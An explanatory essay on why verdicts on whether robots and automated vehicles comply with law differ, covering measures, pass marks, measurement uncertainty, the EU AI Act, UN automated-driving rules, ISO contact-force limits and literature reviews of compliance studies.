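# Why compliance assessments of autonomous systems vary, and what would make them comparable

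## What it means to assess whether an autonomous system complies

A compliance assessment is any procedure that ends in a verdict on whether a system meets a legal or regulatory duty. Robots, driverless cars and autonomous ships all go through such assessments, and one assessor can pass a system that another fails. Similarly, two published studies may both report how well a robot "complied" but give numbers that cannot be compared. The difference may come from the robots, the law, how an assessor read the law, what the assessor measured, or where and when the test took place.

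### Systems and assessors

*Robotics* (2021), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. An arm that a person steers from a distance is therefore a "robotic device", not a robot. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps both definitions. It also has an entry for "compliance", which robot engineers use to mean how an arm yields when something pushes against it. A literature search for "robot compliance" is therefore likely to return papers about flexible joints.

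*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition that includes cars, drones and ships. It counts a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision and control. It also separates the level of autonomy (how closely a human must watch) from its scope (how much the system does alone). A vacuum cleaner that also plans its own cleaning times has more scope than one that only avoids the furniture. Level matters for compliance because it determines who has to follow the rules. In an ordinary car, the driver has to obey the speed limit, but Fisher and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to follow the traffic rules itself.

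Makers, outside certification bodies, regulators and researchers all carry out assessments. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts assessors by their stake in the product:

- A first party provides, designs or owns the product. A consultant who works for the maker and under its control still counts as a first party.
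- A second party has a user's interest in the product. Buyers and consumer groups belong here and so, perhaps surprisingly, do regulators who enforce laws that protect consumers and the public.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Certification bodies normally work in this role.

Researchers do not all fall into one category in this scheme. A team that tests a navigation algorithm it designed is a first party, even if readers assume that a university team is independent.

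Whether a robot has a regulator can depend on where it is used. Winfield and Studley (2023) found in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that a personal care robot in a British care home arguably falls under the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, but that no regulator covers the same robot in a private house.

ISO/IEC define conformity assessment broadly, as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and add that their vocabulary does not address compliance. In legislation, the term has the narrower meaning of a formal procedure, named in a law such as the EU's AI Act, by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets that law's requirements. A researcher who concludes from video that a robot broke a traffic rule has assessed compliance but has not carried out a conformity assessment.

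The words benchmark, standard and certificate are often used interchangeably in casual speech. A benchmark is a set of standardised tests for comparing systems. According to Winfield and Studley, the word comes from the practice of fixing rifles to a bench so that the spread of shots would reflect the rifle and not the marksman. A standard is a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, which a recognised body approves by consensus. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements; ISO/IEC call the maker's own statement a declaration. A delivery robot can therefore top a benchmark without holding a certificate, or hold a certificate for a standard that does not cover pedestrians. The second case is plausible given that Fisher and colleagues found in 2020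 that most standards contained little or nothing on autonomy.

### From law to verdict

Suppose a town passes a by-law requiring delivery robots to keep "a safe distance" from pedestrians. Before anyone can judge whether a robot complies, somebody has to settle each of the following.

1. The legal duty: keep a safe distance from pedestrians. Real duties range from phrases as loose as this one to the numerical limits in parts of the UN rules on automated driving.
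2. The criterion, a testable statement that the assessor derives from the duty. Here it might be "the robot stays out of pedestrians' personal space".
3. The measure, the quantity that the assessor observes to decide whether the criterion holds. Distance in metres is the obvious candidate, though it leaves open which distance.
4. The pass mark, the value that separates compliant from non-compliant: say 0.5 m.
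5. The test conditions: how wide the pavement is, how many people walk on it, how fast the robot travels, how many runs it makes.
6. The assessor, who applies all this and rules on the doubtful cases, such as a child who runs up to the robot to pat it.
7. The verdict.

On its test run, the robot passes five pedestrians, and its closest distances to them are 0.47, 0.80, 0.90, 1.10 and 1.23 metres. One assessor fails the robot because the smallest distance, 0.47 metres, is below the 0.5-metre minimum. Another approves it because the average, 0.90 metres, is well above that minimum. Both assessors use the same log, and neither makes an arithmetical mistake.

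Researchers who study how robots move among people use both kinds of measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists the minimum distance to a human during a run. *RESONATE* (2026), a test of service robots, instead includes an average of minimum distances among its ten measures, and calls the choice of measures "still an open research problem". *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) has eleven measures for one robot's behaviour, four about efficient navigation and seven about social behaviour. These studies are about courtesy and comfort, and none claims to apply a by-law. But an assessor who had to apply a by-law without an official measure would probably look to these studies first.

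The threshold for passing also varies. The 2023 guidelines set it at 0.5 m for "Personal Space Compliance". *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) follows those guidelines but sets the edge of the personal zone at 0.45 m, at which the invented robot passes even when judged by its smallest distance. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) leaves the radius as a variable, on the grounds that comfortable personal space depends on location and culture.

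The way measures are defined can also mislead. In both the 2023 guidelines and the 2026 reward-modeling paper, the "compliance" score is the share of a run that the robot spends *inside* the zone around a person, so a higher score means more intrusion. The 2026 paper computes its social measures only over runs in which the robot reached its goal. This sensibly separates comfort from competence, but it excludes from the distance figures any run in which the robot crowded somebody and then got stuck.

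Disputes at different steps call for different kinds of argument. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adopts a scheme from the social sciences. The scheme starts with a background concept (a broad set of meanings), narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument for that definition, and ends with measurements. It separates conceptual debates, about whether the definition reflects what people want it to reflect, from operational ones, about whether the instrument measures the defined thing. The by-law's "safe distance" is a background concept, the criterion is the explicit definition, and the choice between smallest and average distance is mostly operational. That choice becomes conceptual when someone asks whether the by-law protects each pedestrian or pedestrians in general.

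That scheme does not include the pass mark, because a measurement is complete before anyone compares it with a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), does cover it. The guide describes a conformity test as three operations: measure the property, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do. It classes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions", so the town could not settle whether to write 0.5 m or 0.45 m by measuring more carefully.

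Some assessors judge compliance without producing a number. ISO/IEC distinguish testing, which determines a characteristic by a set procedure, from inspection, which can judge a product against general requirements "on the basis of professional judgement". An inspector could watch the robot for an afternoon and declare its distance safe. The inspector would still be using a criterion, a measure and a pass mark, but without stating them, so a second inspector could not check them.

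### Why two verdicts differ

When two assessments disagree, the cause is one or more of these seven. The pass mark counts here as part of the measure.

| Source of variation | How it could arise with delivery robots |
|---|---|
| Real difference between systems | One robot slows down for pedestrians earlier than the other |
| Law | One town requires "a safe distance", the next requires one metre |
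| Criterion | One assessor counts every pedestrian, another leaves out people who walk up to the robot |
| Measure | Smallest distance or average distance; 0.5 m or 0.45 m |
| Test conditions | A wide, empty pavement or a school gate at closing time |
| Assessor | Two inspectors watch the same video and disagree about whether the robot crowded a man with a pram |
| Chance | The distance sensor errs by a few centimetres, or an unusually large group comes round the corner |

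Only the real difference between systems tells a buyer, a regulator or a pedestrian anything about the robots. A little algebra shows why the others get in the way. The statistical model in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* breaks a test result *y* into a general mean *m*, a bias *B* that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error *e*. If one laboratory tests robot 1 and another tests robot 2, the gap between their results is

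$$y_1 - y_2 = (m_1 - m_2) + (B_1 - B_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

and only the first bracket is about the robots. The second takes in the assessors' habits and the standing conditions at each site, and the third is chance. A reader who sees only the two published results cannot tell the brackets apart. Testing both robots in one laboratory removes most of the second bracket, and repeating the runs shrinks the third. Neither remedy helps if the laboratories worked from different laws, criteria or measures, because *m*₁ and *m*₂ are then different quantities and the subtraction means nothing.

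Chance fits least neatly into the table. Erratic behavior from run to run is a real defect in a robot, so it counts as information about the system. But assessors need many runs to detect it, because they can't distinguish it from luck by comparing one run with another.

Chance also matters most close to the pass mark. Say the distance sensor has a standard uncertainty of 3 cm, its errors are normally distributed, and the assessor knows nothing else about the true distance. A reading of 0.47 m then leaves about a 16% chance that the robot really kept 0.5 m or more. The OIML guide names two possible mistakes, accepting an item that does not conform and rejecting one that does. An assessor can make one less likely, at the risk of more of the other, by choosing a decision rule, a written statement of how uncertainty counts in the verdict. Under a cautious rule, the assessor might accept that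 the robot kept 0.5 m only if the reading is at least 0.56 m. A laboratory using that rule would fail a reading of 0.53 m, while one that takes readings at face value would pass it, although both would report the same pass mark.

### Agreement and validity

Metrology has separate names for agreement within a laboratory and between laboratories. Repeatability is how close results are when the same laboratory repeats the same test. The international vocabulary of metrology (JCGM (2012)) specifies that the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place must stay the same, and that the repeats must occur within a short time. Reproducibility is how close results are when different laboratories or teams run the test, with other operators and equipment at other sites. ISO treats the two as the extremes of precision, with the least variation expected under repeatability conditions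 and the most under reproducibility conditions.

ISO's methods apply only to results on a continuous scale, such as a distance in metres. Verdicts are yes or no, so they are usually compared by inter-rater agreement, which measures how often different assessors reach the same verdict on the same case, typically corrected for agreement expected by chance.

A measure is valid if it captures what the legal duty is about, and perfect agreement between laboratories does not establish that. Suppose three laboratories test the delivery robot, all use the average distance, and all get 0.90 m to within a centimetre. Repeatability and reproducibility are excellent and the verdicts are unanimous, but the robot still came within 0.47 m of somebody. If the by-law exists to protect each person on the pavement, all three verdicts are wrong. Laboratories can also agree on a wrong number. If they all use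 the same model of sensor and it reads 10 cm too long, every result shifts by the same amount, and comparing the results will not reveal the error. JCGM calls this systematic error, the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. Finding it requires a trustworthy reference value from outside the group.

An earlier version of the generative AI paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), lists seven kinds of validity, two of which are easy to apply to the robot. Content validity is whether an instrument covers all relevant aspects of the concept. Distance alone has poor content validity because it doesn't distinguish a robot half a metre away at walking pace from one half a metre away at full speed. The 2022 crowd-navigation paper partly fills this gap with a second measure, the time during which the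 robot's projected path crosses those of pedestrians. Convergent validity is whether an instrument gives results similar to those of other instruments already validated for the same concept. The smallest and the average distance lead to opposite conclusions about the same run, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing but doesn't show which of them to drop.

Some of the spread would remain even with perfect instruments, because the definition of the quantity has limited detail. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty and describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. The by-law does not state whether to measure the distance from the robot's shell or from its centre. For a robot 60 cm wide, that choice alone shifts a sideways reading by 30 cm, ten times the standard uncertainty of the sensor in the example.

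## What laws and standards specify, and what they leave to the assessor

The invented by-law required "a safe distance" and left the rest to whoever tested the robot. Real laws and standards vary widely in how much they specify. The EU's AI Act sets a goal for accuracy without a measure or a number. The UN rules on automated driving compare the vehicle with a good human driver and prescribe what the maker has to document. The ISO standards for industrial robots even set force limits in newtons for each part of the body. When a text specifies less, the assessor has to supply more of the criterion, the measure and the pass mark, so two assessors can differ without either misreading the law.

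### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what this leaves open, starting with the word "accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy means the share of predictions that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. When the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task and told them not to confuse this with statistical accuracy.

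Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, if a child appears in 2 of every 1,000 images from a delivery robot's camera, a detector that never reports a child is 99.8% accurate.

Article 15 doesn't specify the metrics, their relative weights, the test data, or the passing score, so the maker has to choose them. For the delivery robot, the maker might count missed children separately from false alarms, treat one missed child as worse than a hundred needless stops, include images from winter evenings, and accept no more than one miss in 10,000. In most cases the maker also assesses its own conformity, but it must list its metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for relevant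 groups of people. National authorities can dispute its choices once the product is on the market.

The freedom to choose metrics has caused trouble in the neighbouring field of algorithmic fairness. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) describes the many fairness metrics researchers have proposed, some of which no system can satisfy at the same time. A developer can then pick whichever metric makes the system look fair, a practice known as "fairness hacking". The maker of a child detector could do much the same by reporting the share of all images the detector classified correctly but not the share of children it found. The duty to justify metrics would at least let an auditor challenge that choice.

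EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The legislation sets essential requirements, meaning the results to achieve, and the standards supply the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the law, but it may choose another way to comply. The relevant standard for Article 15 is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document, but not which error rates are acceptable or how to trade one kind of error against another. Standards bodies tend to avoid such value judgements, the Act covers very different uses, and scientists in most of those fields have not agreed on thresholds. Two technical reports in preparation, on computer vision and language tasks, will probably leave these questions open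 too.

This forecast concerns an unfinished standard, and the final version could be more specific. But the reasons for the forecast would still apply if the standard were redrafted. It is hard to see what single error rate could suit a melanoma detector, an exam-marking system and a robot. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing these benchmarks. In 2026 they found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that clarified what "appropriate" means.

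The Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, gave makers of high-risk systems more time to comply. Their duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Earlier papers on compliance, including the one by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, give the old dates. The delay helps the standards committees finish, but they do not intend to set a threshold.

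### When a robot counts as high-risk

The accuracy duty applies only to high-risk systems, so an assessor has to classify the robot first. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its use appears on a list in the Act, which includes uses in education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU safety law requires an outside body to assess before sale.

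*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying robots, says that working near people, or somewhere in healthcare, does not by itself make a robot high-risk under Article 6. This seems to be right, since neither route to that classification mentions distance from people. Eide and Holt also had little reason to take the narrow view, because a certification scheme would presumably find more customers if more robots counted as high-risk. Some authors do treat robots that work near people as high-risk by default. This is understandable, because the category is broadly about significant impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, and a heavy robot in a corridor can injure someone.

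The rule can classify similar robots differently, even two that deliver meals at the same speed to residents of the same care home. Delivering meals does not obviously match any listed use, so the classification depends on the product route, and for most robots the relevant product law is the EU's Machinery Regulation. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that this regulation never uses the word "robot" but covers robots as machinery, with exclusions for certain vehicles and seagoing vessels. The regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for riskier machinery, including machinery in which a learning AI system performs a safety function. If the first robot stops for people using a fixed laser scanner and the second using a vision system that learns, the second could be high-risk and the first not under the Act as passed in 2024.

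For machinery, the Omnibus appears to go beyond a delay by removing machinery from the direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements and leaving the Commission to add requirements for such AI under the Machinery Regulation. An assessor of the learning robot would then look in machinery law for the duties that apply. Two studies of the same robot, one before the amendment and one after, could therefore apply different legal duties while both describe their subject as compliance with EU law on AI.

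Machinery law also sets essential health and safety requirements without mandating particular technical solutions, according to Mahler. The maker has to assess risks over the machine's whole life, ensure that an autonomous machine can be supervised, and limit what a self-learning machine can learn. The maker and its assessor have to work out how much supervision is enough and how tight the limits should be, usually with the help of standards.

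### The competent and careful driver

Road vehicles have their own rules. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two parallel texts, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares. The UN Regulation, now No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, a group likely to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to put it into national law. UN News expected entry into force in about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind the rules gave January 2027, as quoted in CTV News' *First global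 rules adopted for self-driving cars*. His date is probably more reliable.

The central duty is that the driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". There is no standard measure of how such a driver performs. An assessor could picture a driving instructor at their best or an average motorist who is sober and awake, and these drivers would not brake equally early. Researchers have built models of the competent driver to fill this gap, but the rules do not prescribe any of them.

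Other duties in the text look stricter but still leave room for judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, quotes a clause from the January draft under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Compliance therefore depends on what caused a collision, and assessors can disagree about that. If an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van following too closely runs into it, one assessor might blame the van and another might blame the car for braking at all. Another clause requires the system to comply with traffic rules, which are set outside the UN text. The Alliance points out that American states and towns write their own traffic laws, many of which call for judgement.

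The rules are much more definite about procedure. Approval under the UN Regulation works roughly as follows.

1. The maker sets up a safety management system, which is a set of organisational processes for handling risk from design to retirement, and an auditor examines it.
2. The maker tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its test tools, simulators included, are credible.
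3. It writes a safety case, in which it makes claims about safety, argues for them and attaches the evidence.
4. The approval authority reviews the safety case and can order tests of its own to confirm the results.
5. After approval, the maker monitors the vehicles in service and reports significant safety events.

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the drafts, the maker proposes a pass mark in its safety case and the authority decides whether to accept it.

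In a paper for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. For a requirement with no such provision, the assessor has to devise the whole test. The United Kingdom asked the group whether to keep the assessment section, align it with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

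Countries that apply the UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. In January, the Swiss representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the British representative replied that it would apply only to those that grant one. One authority's idea of a competent and careful driver can therefore determine whether a system is approved in many countries. Conflicting verdicts will be rare as a result, but agreement between countries will be little evidence that assessments are reproducible, because in most cases only one authority will have assessed the system.

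### What the draft guidance adds

The same working party has drafted a guidance and interpretation document to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. The guidance imposes no new obligations and is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 is due to consider the document in November 2026, and it could be adopted in March 2027.

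The draft wording recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful human driver as a general concept that does not depend on technology. Makers should explain how they determine this concept and how they account for national differences. They may compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, without any presumption that one is better. Two makers could therefore both follow the guidance but use different approaches and produce safety cases that readers could not compare.

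Elsewhere, drafters have tried to leave less to the assessor. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the amendments that governments and other bodies proposed in the spring, including a British one on the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. It clarified that ordinary interactions do not break this duty, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed when the vehicle joins from a slip road or waits to turn across them. An inspector who had planned to count every forced slowdown as disruption would have to change that criterion.

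The European Commission's proposals mostly ask makers for reasons:

- To judge whether tests cover enough situations, an assessor can look at the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A footnote concedes that no single one of these can document coverage by itself.
- For tests of how the vehicle falls back to a safe state, the maker should explain its choice of scenarios and their number. The Commission took out earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.
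- For tests that involve people, by contrast, it encouraged makers to show the calculation behind the number of participants.
- Test laboratories may use ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratory competence that supports traceable and reproducible measurements, but they need no accreditation.

If makers follow this advice, a reader of two safety cases can at least see that one rests on fifty scenarios and the other on five thousand, but the authority still decides whether fifty is enough.

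### Limits in newtons

ISO/TS 15066, *Collaborative robots* (2016), is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for contact between the robot and each region of the body. ISO has since added this material to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its two-part safety standard for industrial robots.

The specification separates clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from impact, in which the person can recoil. The limit for impact is twice the limit for clamping, except at the skull and face, for which the specification gives no impact limit. It also shows how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The method treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k* and assumes that the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision:

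$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\text{so}\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

Here *m*_H is the effective mass of the body part and *m*_R is the effective mass of the robot, which is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. A robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an effective mass of 15 kg. With the specification's values for the body, this robot's speed limits are as follows.

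| Body region | Clamping limit | Impact limit | Highest speed of the example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none given | – |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.67 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 0.56 m/s |

This table leaves assessors far less to argue about than the word "appropriate" does, but they can still disagree. The chest and the hand have the same force limit, but the robot may move two and a half times as fast if it can only reach hands, because a hand is light and gives way. An assessor who assumes that workers only reach towards the robot arm would accept 1.3 m/s, while one who expects somebody to lean in would reject it. A sharp-edged tool may also exceed the pressure limit before it reaches the force limit. Force and pressure measurements also vary with the instrument and procedure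 used. These disagreements are at least easy to locate, since each assessor can point to the body region or contact area that the other left out.

A precise limit can be wrong for the case being assessed. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 rest on a study of pain thresholds in 100 healthy adults, which is a reasonable basis for a factory. An assessor who applied them to a delivery robot outside a school would get repeatable results, but from limits that were not based on children. Force limits also cover only part of what a robot can do wrong. Eide and Holt note that the ISO standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, and do not test whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority. In their example, a care home resident tells a robot to hand over insulin, and the robot could be at fault for doing so even if it moved very gently.

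Because the standard is voluntary, a maker can show in some other way that its robot meets the machinery rules, and the assessor must then once again judge the maker's argument.

### Whether the law should contain the number

The usual argument for open wording is that it does not tie the law to one technology. Mahler contrasts an older method, which put technical specifications directly into legislation, with the EU's present one, which encourages new designs by leaving makers free to choose a solution. Rules tied to one technology have to be amended when the technology changes. In June 2026, WP.29 had to amend roughly 90 regulations to keep them applicable to automated vehicles, including vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Another such change may already be under way. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model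 does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. A rule that prescribed separate tests for perception and planning would fit these systems badly.

A second argument is that nobody yet knows the right number. The Alliance quotes the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards on automated driving do not yet exist. A number written into law today would be partly a guess, and makers would design their vehicles to meet it.

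The argument against open wording is that each assessor must then supply a number, often without writing it down. Two organisations that seldom want the same thing made this complaint when NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft UN template. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, called the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective evaluation criteria. The Alliance wrote that the comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that the draft does not define the baseline or how to demonstrate equivalence. It added that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios suffice, and that the draft does not clearly specify the qualifications an auditor needs. The problem is more serious under American law, because federal vehicle safety standards must be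 objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own compliance.

The two organisations disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and an independent check on each safety case, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance also wants measurable criteria, but it opposes review before deployment and prefers to keep self-certification. Until research produces those criteria, it would have NHTSA rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. This is a weak point in its argument, because "unreasonable risk", like "competent and careful", sets no numerical threshold. Under self-certification, the manufacturer would choose the threshold, and nobody would check it before the vehicle reached the road.

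A law can state the duty in general terms and leave the figure to a document that experts can revise more easily, as ISO did when it carried the contact limits from a 2016 specification into a 2025 standard. EU product law works this way, and the UN guidance could in principle. But prEN 18229-2 will probably omit thresholds, and the UN draft does not favor any one approach to the human driver. The UN group now has a mandate for a second phase, with draft amendments due by January 2029. If the rules take effect in January 2027, authorities could be approving vehicles for two years or more without a common pass mark, and they may never receive one.

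## Literature reviews that tried to compare compliance studies

When single assessments disagree, researchers can collect many of them and look for a pattern. In a systematic review, they search databases with stated terms, screen the results by stated rules and summarise what remains. *Cumplimiento del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 en robótica y sistemas autónomos* (Pita Lorenzo, 2025) is a systematic review of whether robots comply with the AI Act. It concludes that they comply only in part and that the underlying studies are hard to compare with one another, though the second conclusion holds up better than the first.

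### A review of AI Act compliance in robotics

Pita Lorenzo searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus and Web of Science for work in English or Spanish from January 2018 to March 2025. A title or abstract had to contain a term from each of four groups:

- robotics, robot, autonomous, or ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework)
- security or cybersecurity
- framework, tool or methodology
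- "EU 2024/1689" or "AI Act"

To be included, a study had to be peer-reviewed, have some empirical validation, and contain an explicit or "extrapolable" reference to the Act's requirements. Twenty-two studies met these criteria. About 60% were qualitative, such as case studies, reviews of regulations and conceptual frameworks, and 40% were quantitative, such as simulations and experiments. Half dealt with explainable AI, 30% with cybersecurity and 20% with real-time human supervision. Only 40% explicitly addressed the Act's transparency requirements, and 30% had a mechanism for intervening after a failure.

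Pita Lorenzo concludes that developers have made progress on risk management and encrypted communication, but not on explaining decisions, supervising robots in real time, or tracing what information a robot had. She adds that researchers do not agree on evaluation criteria and use such varied methods that their results are hard to compare directly.

### What "40% address transparency" can mean

Forty per cent of 22 is 8.8, so the figure presumably represents nine studies. If the 22 studies were a random sample from a larger literature, nine of 22 would be compatible with a true share between 23% and 61%. Because they are not a random sample, even that wide range understates the uncertainty.

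Pita Lorenzo also describes the nine studies inconsistently, which makes it unclear what they did. The abstract calls them solutions that explicitly incorporate transparency requirements, the discussion calls them studies that explicitly address transparency and explainability, and the conclusions call them solutions with mechanisms that *satisfy* the requirements. A paper that only argues that robots should explain themselves would count under the discussion's description but not under that of the conclusions. Pita Lorenzo gives no scale that would show which description applies. Half of the studies used explainable AI to make robots more transparent, which is more than the 40% that addressed transparency. Both figures can be right if some of the studies that used explainable AI ignored the legal requirement, but the reader has to guess whether they did. The 30% figure for intervention after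 failures appears only in the abstract, and the nearest figure in the body is the 20% for real-time supervision.

The denominator also has problems. Every search result had to mention security, so the search would have missed a study of emergency stops that never used the word. The percentages therefore describe research on robot security, not robots in general. The word "extrapolable" also lets in studies written before the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. If a 2018 paper doesn't mention a duty from 2024, that is little evidence about the robot it describes. The published search terms would seldom find such a paper, though, because its abstract could not name the Act. Either the actual search was wider than those terms or the review included few early studies, and it has no table of the 22 studies that would show which.

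Pita Lorenzo treats robots that interact directly with people as high-risk by default, so some of the robots may not have had the duties in question.

The review also shows signs of haste. The abstract gives 243 initial records and the text gives 365. The smaller count may exclude duplicates, but the review presents both as the starting number. The reference list credits one paper to the placeholder names "J. Doe and R. Roe", and the next entry has the same title with different authors. Further down, a stray sentence offers additional references. These problems don't prove that the percentages are wrong, but they are a reason not to rely on them.

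Even an error-free count of papers would not show how many robots have a given feature. A manufacturer can fit an emergency stop to ten thousand robots without publishing anything about it, while a university team publishes five papers on the transparency module of one prototype. If these were the only robots, every paper would address transparency, though only one robot would have a transparency module. A paper that discusses a duty also does not show that its robot meets the duty. Showing that would take a criterion, a measure and a test.

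### Scoring papers on a shared scale

A review can at least define its categories. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, scored 35 papers that apply language models to tasks such as traffic prediction and fleet dispatching. They picked eight duties from the AI Act and gave each paper a score from 1 to 5 on each of them:

1. The paper does not mention the duty.
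2. It acknowledges the duty but offers no method.
3. It tests for it once.
4. It implements and documents a mechanism.
5. It builds automated compliance into the development process.

The average was 3.03 for defining accuracy metrics, 1.57 for resilience to errors and attacks, 1.17 for cybersecurity and 1.00 for summarising training data, which no paper mentioned at all. These scores are much more informative than "40% address transparency", because a reader who thinks a paper deserved a 3 rather than a 2 can say why. Conti and colleagues also print average scores for each paper, so readers can check the summary. For instance, they write that isolated peak scores of 5 prove that compliance is technically feasible, but the highest score for risk management in their table is 3.

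The scale has limits, since a score of 1 shows only that a paper did not discuss a duty, and the system itself may not be defective. Three of the eight duties apply only to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so a team that forecast taxi demand with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 1 for leaving out tests that the Act never required of it. Conti and colleagues excluded human oversight because they regard it as a matter for commercial deployment, so their results cannot be compared with Pita Lorenzo's figure for intervention after failures.

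The two reviews seem to contradict each other on cybersecurity, since one reports progress and the other finds almost nothing. Much of the difference could come from the search terms, because Pita Lorenzo required the word "security" or "cybersecurity" and Conti and colleagues did not.

### What reviews of robot testing could count

Reviews of robot testing and verification are older and larger, and have had similar problems. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) aimed to give an overview rather than combine specific evidence, because the field was still immature. Three other reviews covered far more papers. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) sorted papers by the categories that software engineers use for tests. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) looked at models,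 measures, tools and evidence of industrial use. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) counted mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying what a robot does.

| Review | Records from the database search | Papers included | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chur and colleagues | 21,068 | 247, of which 49 came from a separate manual search | 43 papers focus on testing in simulation, 13 on testing in the real world |
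| Araujo and colleagues | 10,735 | 195 | Researchers most often write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time |
| Azaiez and colleagues | 20,764 | 181 | 130 papers use model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states |

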